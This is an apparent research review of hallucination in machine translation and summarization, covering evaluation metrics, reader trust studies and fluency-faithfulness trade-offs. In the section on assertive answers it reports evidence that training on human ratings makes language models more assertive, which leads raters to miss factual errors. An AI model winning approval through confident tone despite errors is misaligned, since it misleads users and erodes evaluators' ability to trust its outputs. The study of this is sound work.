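The true text scores slightly higher. The false text matches a larger share of one-, two- and three-word runs, and would lead by 0.60 to 0.57 if BLEU stopped at three. Four-word runs reverse the order because "coffee shop" gives the true text two matches that the false text misses by using "pub". Without the full stops, the false text matches no four-word runs and scores zero unless the evaluator uses a smoothed version of BLEU, while the true text scores 0.47.

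So Reiter's guess was wrong for the standard form of BLEU, but a slightly different example supports the point. "Cotto is a café near The Bakers." is true, yet it scores 0.44, the same as the sentence about a pub, because neither "café" nor "pub" occurs in the reference and BLEU gives no credit for near matches. BLEU was also meant for whole test sets, where chance matches in single sentences matter less.

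Results on real test sets are more convincing evidence of the same weakness. On unfamiliar subjects, the neural and phrase-based systems of Müller and colleagues had nearly the same BLEU scores but hallucinated at very different rates. The researchers conclude that automatic scores alone can be misleading here because the two systems fail in different ways.

BLEU can penalize hallucinations heavily. A translation about gamers will score close to zero against a reference about incentives because the two share almost no words. But a low score doesn't identify hallucination, since a legitimate paraphrase or garbled text with the right meaning can also score badly. Averaging scores hides the problem further. In the comments on Reiter's post, he and a reader discuss the possibility that hallucination in translation is rare but very bad when it happens. It would then greatly affect a system's worst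 case but barely change its average, which is what BLEU measures.

Researchers designed some of the new tests in direct response to these problems. Reiter wanted a measure that would extract the content of a generated text and check that all of it was genuine. He noted that Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar measure for restaurant descriptions, and Rohrbach and colleagues had proposed one for image captions. Both methods required knowing in advance what kinds of content the input could hold, so neither would transfer easily to news articles.

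Martindale and colleagues built a more general test because a high BLEU score is good evidence that a translation is adequate, but a low one is poor evidence that it isn't. Their method represents each word as a list of numbers, arranged so that words with similar meanings have similar lists, and groups similar words into clusters. The number of clusters, I, serves as a measure of how much information a text contains. For an output S and a reference R, the share of the output's information that also appears in the reference is

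[I(S) + I(R) − I(S and R pooled)] / I(S)

Suppose the output forms four clusters, the reference five, and the two combined six. The output and reference then share three clusters, so three-quarters of the output's information has a counterpart in the reference and a quarter may be invented. Dividing by I(R) instead gives the share of the reference's information that the output preserves, here three-fifths.

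The version that detects lost content had a correlation of 0.54 with human adequacy scores for single segments. The version that detects added content had a correlation of 0.47, barely above BLEU's 0.46. The first version may have done better because the human graders cared more about missing content than about added content.

The new test still compared the output with a reference instead of the source. One Chinese segment in the TED collection says that crow parents teach their children, but the English reference mentions only "parents". A faithful translation that mentions crows would therefore seem to add information. Tests that compare the output with its source avoid this problem. In summarization, one such test, an entailment classifier, agreed with human judgements of faithfulness more closely than ROUGE did.

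### Other reasons for the attention

Even if all four premises were true, most of the interest in hallucination might have another explanation. The simplest is that neural systems hallucinate more, and that fluency has little to do with it. This is at least partly right for unfamiliar subjects. The neural system in the medical experiment got more sentences wrong, and Koehn and Knowles had already seen neural systems produce output unrelated to the source when the subject changed. On familiar subjects the evidence suggests the opposite, since the Croatian annotators marked fewer mistranslations and additions in the neural output. A researcher who tried a new translation system on a wide range of texts would have seen fewer errors in most places and, in some, complete sentences that had nothing to do with the source.

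For summarization, a change in method is a better explanation than a change in fluency. Abstractive systems could use words that were not in the document, but their summaries were not noticeably more fluent than the sentences in extractive summaries, which were already as fluent as the journalists who wrote them. The false names and dates that researchers then found were a new kind of error that the older systems could hardly make, rather than an old one that had become easier to see.

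Much the same is true of data-to-text generation. Template systems already produced grammatical sentences, and Reiter describes hallucination as much less of a problem for rule-based systems in general. Neural systems brought more varied wording but also a new kind of error.

These tasks make up a large part of the research. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 experiments from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged hallucinations in generated text. Thirty-one concerned summarization and nine data-to-text generation. An argument based on phrase-based translation therefore doesn't cover the history of the tasks in most of these experiments. Fluency may still have helped make hallucination more visible in a different way, since developers would hardly have moved from copying sentences to writing new ones if the new ones had been unreadable.

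Mass use of chatbots is the remaining candidate. Schmidtová and colleagues searched the papers from nine leading conferences and journals for "hallucination" and "confabulation".

| Year | Papers | Papers using either word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,841 | 36 | 2.0% |
| 2020 | 1,671 | 57 | 3.4% |
| 2021 | 1,606 | 79 | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 1,706 | 136 | 8.0% |
| 2023 | 2,539 | 349 | 13.7% |
| 2024 | 3,055 | 748 | 24.5% |

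ChatGPT appeared too late in 2022 to influence most of that year's papers. By then the share had quadrupled in three years, growing about 60 per cent a year, and it tripled in the next two, growing about 75 per cent a year. Chatbots therefore seem to have sped up a trend that was already well under way. They may have had a much larger effect on the absolute number of papers, because most of the papers date from 2023 and 2024.

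Longer or more careful papers can't account for much of the rise, because the share mentioning human evaluation, counted in the same way, grew only from 24.2 to 31.4 per cent. But a paper can use either word without studying hallucination, and only 47 papers had one of them in the title in 2024, up from one in 2019. Some of the growth must also come from researchers adopting "hallucination" for errors they would once have called unfaithful, inconsistent or wrong.

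Before chatbots, the public had noticed the problem on a smaller scale in machine translation. A reader of Reiter's post typed "you are such a pxt" into Google's translator, using his own initials, and got the Chinese for "you are such a friend". He reported that people in China were doing the same with celebrities' names on translation sites and arguing about the results on social media. A phrase-based system would typically have copied "pxt" into the output, leaving people little to argue about.

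The figures from Schmidtová and colleagues start in 2019, so they cannot show how much of the interest began with fluent translation. Neural systems, some of them hybrids, had already produced the best translations in every language direction at WMT in 2017. A fair test would need the same count for the years around 2016, and would also need to include the other terms researchers then used for the same errors.

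## Why a reader finds a fluent hallucination harder to notice

Researchers learned to recognise hallucination by comparing outputs with their sources, which most readers cannot do. Someone using a translation app usually can't read the original, and someone asking a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer. They can judge only whether the text reads well and makes sense. Any reader would notice untranslated Farsi words in the middle of an English sentence, but nothing in a fluent mistranslation such as "there's a lot of gamers" shows that it is wrong.

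Better fluency may therefore have made hallucination easier for researchers to notice but harder for readers. Experiments mostly support the claim about readers, though in one, some readers also missed broken text, and in others, readers noticed fluent errors when the content was strange enough.

### Trust after a bad translation

In their 2018 pilot study, Martindale and Carpuat tested how much one bad translation lowers people's trust in the system behind it. Participants in an online survey read five English translations of news passages, supposedly all from the same system. The first three and the last were good translations, the same for everyone. The fourth was good for one group, disfluent for the second, and fluent but wrong in meaning for the third. After rating each translation and the system, participants read a human translation of the passage and could change their ratings.

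Among the 32 of 89 people analyzed who saw the disfluent translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, then recovered after the next good translation. Among the 28 who saw the misleading one, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Martindale and Carpuat had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to feel deceived once they read the correct human translation. But average trust in the misleading translation itself was 3.00 before people saw the human translation and 3.11 afterwards.

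Readers had no reason to distrust the misleading translation at first, but it is harder to explain why they still trusted it after the correction. They may not have noticed that the two versions disagreed, since the survey checked only that they had understood the machine translation, not the human one. The study also used only one example of each kind. Earlier graders had given the disfluent example fairly low marks for adequacy as well, so bad grammar may not fully explain the loss of trust. Even before the test, 57 per cent of the misleading group had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31 per cent of the disfluent group.

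*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which readers had to act on the translations. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They read her messages in Spanish and in machine translation, rated each translation, and chose which of two photographs showed the place. In one message, "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" was mistranslated as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed visitors towards a display of sticky notes instead of a floor covered in writing.

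Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed fluency errors but not errors of meaning, much as in the earlier study. Those who knew Spanish well noticed both. Those who knew no Spanish noticed neither, even though native English speakers had detected the fluency errors from the English alone when the researchers tested the materials.

That last result counts against the idea that broken text makes readers notice errors. However, only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Some of the errors were also mild, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase," which is odd but not gibberish. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these visitors often relied on a translation because they couldn't assess it and had no other information, not because they assumed it was right. Someone who knows no Spanish may also be unable to tell whether an odd phrase comes from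 the translator or from the original.

Readers also differ in how much they trust natural-sounding text. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) tested a translation that a generative AI system had revised to read more naturally. The smoother style seems to have hidden a good deal of imprecision, but Spanish participants were generally less inclined than Chinese participants to trust the revision.

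### What makes a translation believable

In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) measured how convincing translations are to someone who can't check them. They asked 63 professional translators to assess neural translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean, with 1,976 segments in each language. The translators scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then read the original and scored adequacy.

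Believability had a correlation of 0.94 with fluency and 0.73 with adequacy. Of the fluent segments, 93 per cent were believable, compared with 10 per cent of the disfluent ones. About 22 per cent of the inadequate segments were believable, or roughly 11 per cent of all segments. (The published table could also mean 22 per cent of all segments. But then most of the inadequate Arabic translations would have been believable, and Martindale and colleagues write that most inadequate translations were not.)

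These percentages don't show how often people believe machine translations in general. A segment counted as fluent, believable or adequate if it scored above the annotators' average, so about half the segments received each label more or less automatically. This is why the share of believable but inadequate translations is so much higher than the 1 or 2 per cent that studies with stricter thresholds found. Scoring fluency and believability together may have made the two scores more similar, and professional translators may be more suspicious than other readers.

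Believability predicted adequacy slightly better than fluency did (0.73 against 0.69), so the translators apparently judged believability by more than grammar. They found "we need a human body. we should eat it." fluent but not believable. They believed "three days later, this disappeared, and a week later, there was no complaints" despite its grammar, but it was wrong. They found "this is my lady" both fluent and believable, and it was also wrong. Implausible content can therefore warn a reader even when the grammar is perfect, but a translation like "this is my lady" has neither implausible content nor bad grammar to warn them.

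Context can make a wrong translation more believable. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). Facebook's software had translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. His photograph showed him smiling beside a bulldozer. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and the officers concluded that he was planning to do the same. They realised their mistake while questioning him and let him go.

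The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) says the police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account. The original Arabic was available to the police all along, but apparently nobody who could read it was checking.

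The case is better evidence that believable translations are dangerous than that fluent ones are, since a two-word phrase is almost always fluent. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* notes that Facebook had announced a move to neural translation that August, but this doesn't establish that an older system would have avoided the error. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) proposed several explanations, including confusion with an Arabic word for "slaughter" that differs by one letter, but none could confirm the cause.

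### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes in information, whereas linguistic fluency is a property of the text itself. According to *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021), processing fluency depends on factors such as contrast, fonts, handwriting, the clarity of a recording and how familiar a speaker's accent is. A grammatical sentence in pale yellow letters on a white page has high linguistic fluency but low processing fluency.

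Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether ease of reading affects belief. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which did not. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easier ones significantly more often, even though the colour of the text is no evidence of whether a statement is true.

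The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect on whether people believe it, about 0.49 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 70 studies.

Ungrammatical sentences are harder to read, which may partly explain why readers trust a translation system less after seeing them. But bad grammar, unlike a pale colour, is also evidence that the system is performing poorly, so the loss of trust may be a sensible conclusion. Martindale and Carpuat found that trust fell by about 0.9 standard deviations after the disfluent translation, nearly seven times the effect of colour. The comparison is rough, because trust in a system is different from belief in a statement, but it suggests that ease of reading explains only part of the drop.

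Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a source text beside either an easy-to-read translation by a language model or a version the researchers had revised to stay closer to the source. If people judged mainly by ease of reading, they should have preferred the readable version.

Participants rated the more faithful translation higher for simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for complex literary and philosophical prose. Mao and colleagues conclude that people can have a source in front of them without being able to use it to judge a translation. For the complex texts, ease of reading could have cancelled out the advantage of greater faithfulness, but the study did not measure these influences separately.

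The link between ease of processing and perceived truth can change. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, trained people to associate ease with falsehood. The training worked better when the ease came from colour contrast than from repetition. People who have repeatedly caught a chatbot making fluent mistakes might learn a similar association, though the experiments did not test this.

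### Assertive answers and long explanations

Current chatbots make so few grammatical mistakes that readers can learn little from the grammar about whether an answer is right. Tone and length still vary, and both can affect how much readers believe an answer.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors in the outputs. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals to answer.

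| Style | Factual errors: crowd workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misuse of the request: crowd workers | Misuse of the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

As the writing became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors but the crowd workers found fewer. The last two columns cover outputs that misrepresented or changed information in the user's request, which is close to unfaithfulness. The crowd workers missed many of these errors, although some requests contained the whole news article to be summarized. Making the language simpler or more complex did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowd workers reported.

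The researchers judged at most about 60 outputs per style, and they knew what they expected to find. The pattern is too strong for small errors in their judgements to remove, but the exact rates are uncertain.

Assertiveness also correlated with people's overall quality scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained on many human preferences, wrote more assertively than other models whose outputs people rated equally good.

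Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read answers from three language models, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

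In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how much certainty they expressed. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong. Their score for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they had little besides the wording to judge by.

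Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people rated wrong answers to everyday questions almost as accurate as right ones. Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing by it, and gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. On a five-point accuracy scale, the wrong answers averaged 3.63 and the right ones 3.78.

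People could detect the physics error using only a school formula, yet there was no clear sign that they caught it more easily than the other errors. Once the researchers revealed which answers were right, trust in the right and wrong answers differed by nearly two standard deviations. People cared a great deal about accuracy, but most could not judge it from the screenshot. The experiment did not ask them to look anything up, and in a separate survey by Warren and colleagues, most users reported checking chatbot answers at least some of the time.

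Readers do much better when they have just seen the source and have only one sentence to check against it. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, followed by a sentence from an AI-generated description, one word at a time. Half of the sentences contained a hallucination. Participants correctly judged whether the sentence matched the picture 84 per cent of the time. The researchers chose sentences with clear errors, so ordinary descriptions might be harder to judge.

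Zhu and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the participants' brains. Within about a quarter of a second, hallucinated words that people spotted produced stronger responses than accurate words. Hallucinations that people missed produced no such increase, which suggests that readers often failed to register anything unusual, rather than having a doubt and dismissing it.

Surveys that ask people about hallucinations will overrepresent the obvious ones, because participants can report only those they noticed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 per cent of participants reported having encountered hallucinations, and more than half of those identified them mainly by poor content.

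### Warnings, stated doubt and citations

A general warning helps readers a little. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write a correct answer to each of 54 questions, a version with a subtle falsehood and a version with an obvious one. In one set, "white" became "a pale violet hue" in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one. The 419 participants rated how accurate the answers seemed, and half of them also saw a notice that responses might contain inaccurate information.

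| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle falsehoods identified | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious falsehoods identified | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of correct answers (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Encouragingly, the warning did not make people more suspicious of correct answers, even though it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. But participants still missed about two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods, and the warning did not stop them from liking or sharing false answers. The difference between the two kinds of falsehood shows that some fluent errors are easier to notice than others, because readers can reject them using what they already know.

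Experts may notice more hallucinations when they are given specific errors to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten scholars evaluated answers to academic questions. Only one to three of them mentioned any particular type of hallucination unprompted, and one noticed a false citation by chance because it garbled the scholar's own name. Once the scholars had a checklist of possible errors, hallucinations were among the problems they identified most often.

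Wording that expresses doubt can also help if it matches the model's chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues took the ratings from their second experiment and kept only those where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

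Confidence signals that don't match accuracy can mislead people just as easily. Warren and colleagues labeled answers "high confidence" or "low confidence" regardless of whether they were right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62, about the same as the difference between their ratings of correct and incorrect answers. In interviews, people also disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked.

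Citations can make an answer more convincing to readers who never open them. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations. The estimated effect on preference was 0.29 for citations that supported the claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that a chatbot's citation rate did not predict its accuracy.

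Citations work better when they draw attention to a mismatch. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations in a data-analysis chatbot. Citations that highlighted inconsistencies between a statement and the underlying data appeared to make people rate incorrect statements as less accurate. Showing the code behind a statement was less effective, because people had to follow the logic themselves and some still missed the error.

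Highlighting possible errors does not always help. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested several aids for people who could read only the original text and had to decide whether a Spanish translation was safe to send. Highlighting did not significantly improve their decisions, but translating the Spanish back into their own language did, as did a table of questions and answers about the content. Both of these gave people something in their own language to compare with the original, though people were still better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones.

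## Whether fluency and faithfulness trade off against each other

Because readers so easily miss errors in fluent text, it is tempting to conclude that systems become fluent at the expense of faithfulness. That could mean any of three things:

- Better systems are less faithful than worse ones.
- Among several outputs for one source, the more fluent ones are less faithful.
- A developer who pushes a system towards one quality loses some of the other.

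Studies of translation mostly contradict the claim about better systems but give some support to the other two claims, at least when the translations are already good. In summarization, how much a system copies from its source matters more than how fluent it is.

### Simpson's paradox in translation

WMT's organisers found in 2007 that systems' fluency and adequacy scores rose and fell together. Yet it also seems obvious that capturing every detail of a sentence can make its translation clumsy. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), who call adequacy "accuracy", argue in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* that both observations can be right. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. The invented ratings below, out of 25, illustrate this.

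| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, version A | 24 | 22 |
| Easy sentence, version B | 23 | 23 |
| Easy sentence, version C | 22 | 24 |
| Hard sentence, version A | 14 | 12 |
| Hard sentence, version B | 13 | 13 |
| Hard sentence, version C | 12 | 14 |

Among translations of the same sentence, accuracy falls by one point for every point that fluency rises, so the correlation is −1. Across all six translations, the correlation is +0.95 because the easy sentence's translations are both more fluent and more accurate than the hard sentence's. A translator choosing among versions of the hard sentence still faces the trade-off, even though the pooled correlation is positive.

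Lim and colleagues give a real example with German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book." One uses *gab* ("gave"), which is natural but slightly less exact than "issued", and scores 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. Another uses the exact verb in a tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing, and scores 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency.

The main data are WMT translations in which people marked every error. Each translation starts with 25 points for accuracy and 25 for fluency, and loses five points for each major error and one for each minor error. The two scores had a correlation of 0.39 over the whole collection, but the correlation was negative for most individual source segments. In a second collection, of translations by Russian learners, the overall correlation was close to zero, and the correlation was again negative for most segments.

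Bayes' rule suggests why accuracy and fluency can trade off. It ranks translations y of a source x by p(x | y) × p(y), where the first term stands for accuracy and the second for fluency. A competent translator considers only candidates for which this product is close to its maximum. Because the product is roughly the same for all of them, a candidate with a higher value for one term must have a lower value for the other. Bad translations, whose product is lower, can be both clumsy and wrong. In simulations by Lim and colleagues, the trade-off was stronger among the best tenth of candidates than among all of them.

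However, sentence difficulty cannot explain the 2007 result, because the competing systems translated the same sentences. Differences in the systems' overall quality are the more likely cause.

The scoring method may also have produced some of the negative correlations. Each error counts against either accuracy or fluency, so if two translations have the same number of errors, the one with more accuracy errors must have fewer fluency errors. More importantly for hallucination, any output that the annotators labelled a "non-translation" automatically received zero for both qualities. A fluent sentence unrelated to its source would therefore count as completely disfluent. The study is good evidence of a trade-off between small errors in accuracy and small errors in fluency, but it provides little evidence about whether the most fluent outputs are the most likely to be hallucinations.

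### The limit on accuracy and naturalness

In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) proved that, under their definitions, a translation system can almost never maximise accuracy and naturalness at once. Accuracy is a system's average score on any measure that compares its output with the source or a reference. Naturalness is a property of the system's whole output, and it is perfect if no observer could reliably tell that output from texts originally written in the target language.

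A system that ignored its source and printed random newspaper sentences would be perfectly natural and completely useless. At the other extreme is the most accurate system possible. What it writes depends on what the source texts contain and how the source language expresses it, so its overall mix of words and constructions will almost never match that of original writing. Between these extremes, let

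A(N) = the highest accuracy possible for a system whose naturalness is at least N

Raising the required naturalness N rules out some systems and adds none, so the best achievable accuracy A(N) can only fall or stay level. For many measures of naturalness, the curve also gets steeper as N rises, so the last gains in naturalness reduce accuracy the most.

The theorem does not establish how large the tradeoff is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between German and Japanese. The theorem also does not apply to single sentences, many of which have translations that are both accurate and natural.

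Their example is the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*, in which the noun shows that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses that detail, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. The natural version is less adequate but still faithful, because the source supports everything in it. Fluency conflicts with faithfulness when natural phrasing requires adding information, as when a translator into French must choose a sex for "my friend". The proof doesn't distinguish omissions from additions, because its measure of accuracy covers both.

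To estimate the curve, Flamich and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the WMT 2024 test set. They then picked the best candidate for each sentence repeatedly, each time giving more weight to naturalness and less to accuracy. The curve fell, as the theorem predicts, but this procedure would produce a falling curve from almost any set of candidates, unless the most accurate translation of every sentence was also the most natural.

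The human ratings of systems that competed at WMT in 2024 are stronger evidence. Adequacy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the best, the more adequate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly in English to German and Japanese to Chinese. The translation company Unbabel had clearly tuned its system for the automatic measure COMET. The system led the automatic scores and did well on adequacy, but it lost fluency, and human judges preferred some of its rivals.

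Pushing a system towards fluency or faithfulness seems to reduce the other only when the system has little room left to improve. This fits the earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues, who trained translation models to rely more on the source and found that human ratings of both adequacy and fluency improved.

### Which quality the measures reward

In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of systems from WMT's 2023 and 2024 tests. In 330 of the 463 pairs (71 per cent), the system with better adequacy also had better fluency. This is direct evidence against the idea that more fluent systems are generally less accurate, although 133 exceptions are too many to ignore.

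In those exceptions, an automatic measure that gives one overall score has to favour either adequacy or fluency. Most favoured adequacy. COMET did so 67 per cent of the time, MetricX-24 64 per cent and BLEU 71 per cent. Gemma 3, a language model that scored translations only by their probability, favoured fluency 62 per cent of the time.

The tests that researchers use to choose between measures also favor adequacy over fluency. WMT judges a measure by how well its ranking of systems agrees with a ranking based on all the errors people marked. The competing systems differ more in adequacy (average variance 0.36) than in fluency (0.12), so adequacy largely decides the human ranking.

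To reduce this imbalance, Shayegh and colleagues assembled artificial systems from existing translations. The first contained the most adequate translation of each sentence, the second contained the next most adequate, and so on. They built another set the same way, ranking translations by fluency. When they tested 13 measures on these artificial systems, CometKiwi 22 XXL, a version of COMET that works without a reference, fell from first to seventh, and a version of MetricX that they had trained themselves rose from seventh to third.

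A developer who tunes a translator to the usual measures is therefore more likely to sacrifice fluency than adequacy. That may be the right choice for a contract or a medical leaflet, and Shayegh and colleagues don't say how much each quality should count. Adequacy in these tests also covers omissions, so a measure that favours adequacy isn't necessarily good at detecting invented content.

### Copying in summaries

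A summary made of sentences copied from an article is faithful unless the sentences are combined in a misleading way. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a question-answering test for summaries, reports that errors became more frequent as models reworded more. A new method can therefore appear to make summaries more faithful when it has only made the system copy more.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying alone improves faithfulness. They took Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline, and split the training examples into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the article. They then trained a separate BART model, a pretrained summarizer, on each group. None of the four models had any special training in faithfulness, so they served as controls. Three annotators judged each output for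 200 articles.

| Control, by training group | Words from the article (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |

Straight lines between these points give the expected faithfulness at any level of copying. The next table compares that figure with the results for an ordinary BART model and three attempts to improve it. The first is loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of filtering out hard-to-predict examples. The second trains only on words that an automatic checker marks as supported. The third, built by Ladhak and colleagues, picks whichever of the four controls' outputs copies least while still passing a faithfulness check.

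| System | Words from the article (%) | Judged faithful (%) | Expected from copying alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Training on supported words | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss truncation scored almost four points higher than the ordinary model on faithfulness, but it also copied more, and a control that copied as much would have scored at least as well. This casts doubt on earlier evidence that the method reduces invention. Only the selector scored higher than its level of copying predicts, and its margin of 2.5 points is small, about 15 of 600 judgements. On a second collection, of how-to articles, training on supported words also beat the controls.

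The trade-off is not fixed. Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements themselves to pick the best of the four controls' outputs for each article. Of the judgements on the chosen outputs, 98 per cent were favourable, though only 63.6 per cent of the words came from the article. Picking the highest-rated of four outputs inflates the result, since some ratings are high by luck. Still, for nearly every article, at least one model produced a faithful rewording.

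Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, controlled copying in a different way. They left the trained model alone and penalised copied passages as it wrote. For each run of L copied words, they multiplied the summary's probability by

2^(−L²/h²)

where h sets the strength of the penalty. If h is 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight in a row cuts it to a sixteenth. Two separate four-word runs cut it only to a quarter, so the model has a strong incentive to break up long passages. Turning the penalty into a reward makes the model copy more.

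They applied this to BART models trained on different news collections. At each setting, annotators judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries. Dreyer and colleagues call the result "factuality", by which they mean agreement with the article. Rewording runs from 0 per cent for a pure copy to 100 per cent for entirely new phrasing.

| Training collection | Usual rewording (%) | Faithful at usual rewording (%) | Faithful at 50% rewording (%) |
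|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 17.6 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| Multi-News, 800 words of source | 37.0 | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| Multi-News, 500 words of source | 45.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| XSum | 80.8 | 45.3 | 56.7 |

The CNN/Daily Mail and XSum models were 46 points apart with their usual settings and 28 points apart at equal rewording, so differences in copying account for about two-fifths of the original gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the training data, since XSum's reference summaries contain many details that their articles lack. But each model summarized articles from its own collection, and some articles may be harder than others. The XSum figure is also a slight extrapolation, because even a strong reward for copying reduced that model's rewording only to 55.8 per cent.

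The two Multi-News models allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same articles, but one received only the first 500 words of each group while the other received the first 800. The shorter limit removed material that the reference summaries still mentioned, and the model with the shorter source was less faithful at every comparable level of rewording. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that it had learned to hallucinate more.

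A copied sentence is usually as fluent as a new one, so this evidence does not show that fluency causes unfaithfulness. Human judges rating informativeness and coherence preferred CNN/Daily Mail summaries written with a moderate penalty on copying, but the penalty lowered faithfulness from 91.2 to 87.0 per cent. For XSum, judges preferred the summaries written without a penalty. A better model can also be more faithful without copying much more. On XSum, 45.3 per cent of BART's summaries were faithful, compared with 36.8 per cent for BertSum, an older system in which only the part that reads the article was pretrained. The two models reworded the articles to a similar degree, at 80.2 and 82.8 per cent.

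### How faithful recent models are

By 2023, language models had become faithful enough on short news articles that newer tests needed longer and harder sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated one such test, FACTS Grounding, in December 2025. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Its response passes if the document supports every claim that needs support and the response properly addresses the request. The second condition stops a model from scoring well with vague answers such as "The company faced challenges". Some faithful responses fail because they are unhelpful, so the score is not simply 100 minus the hallucination rate.

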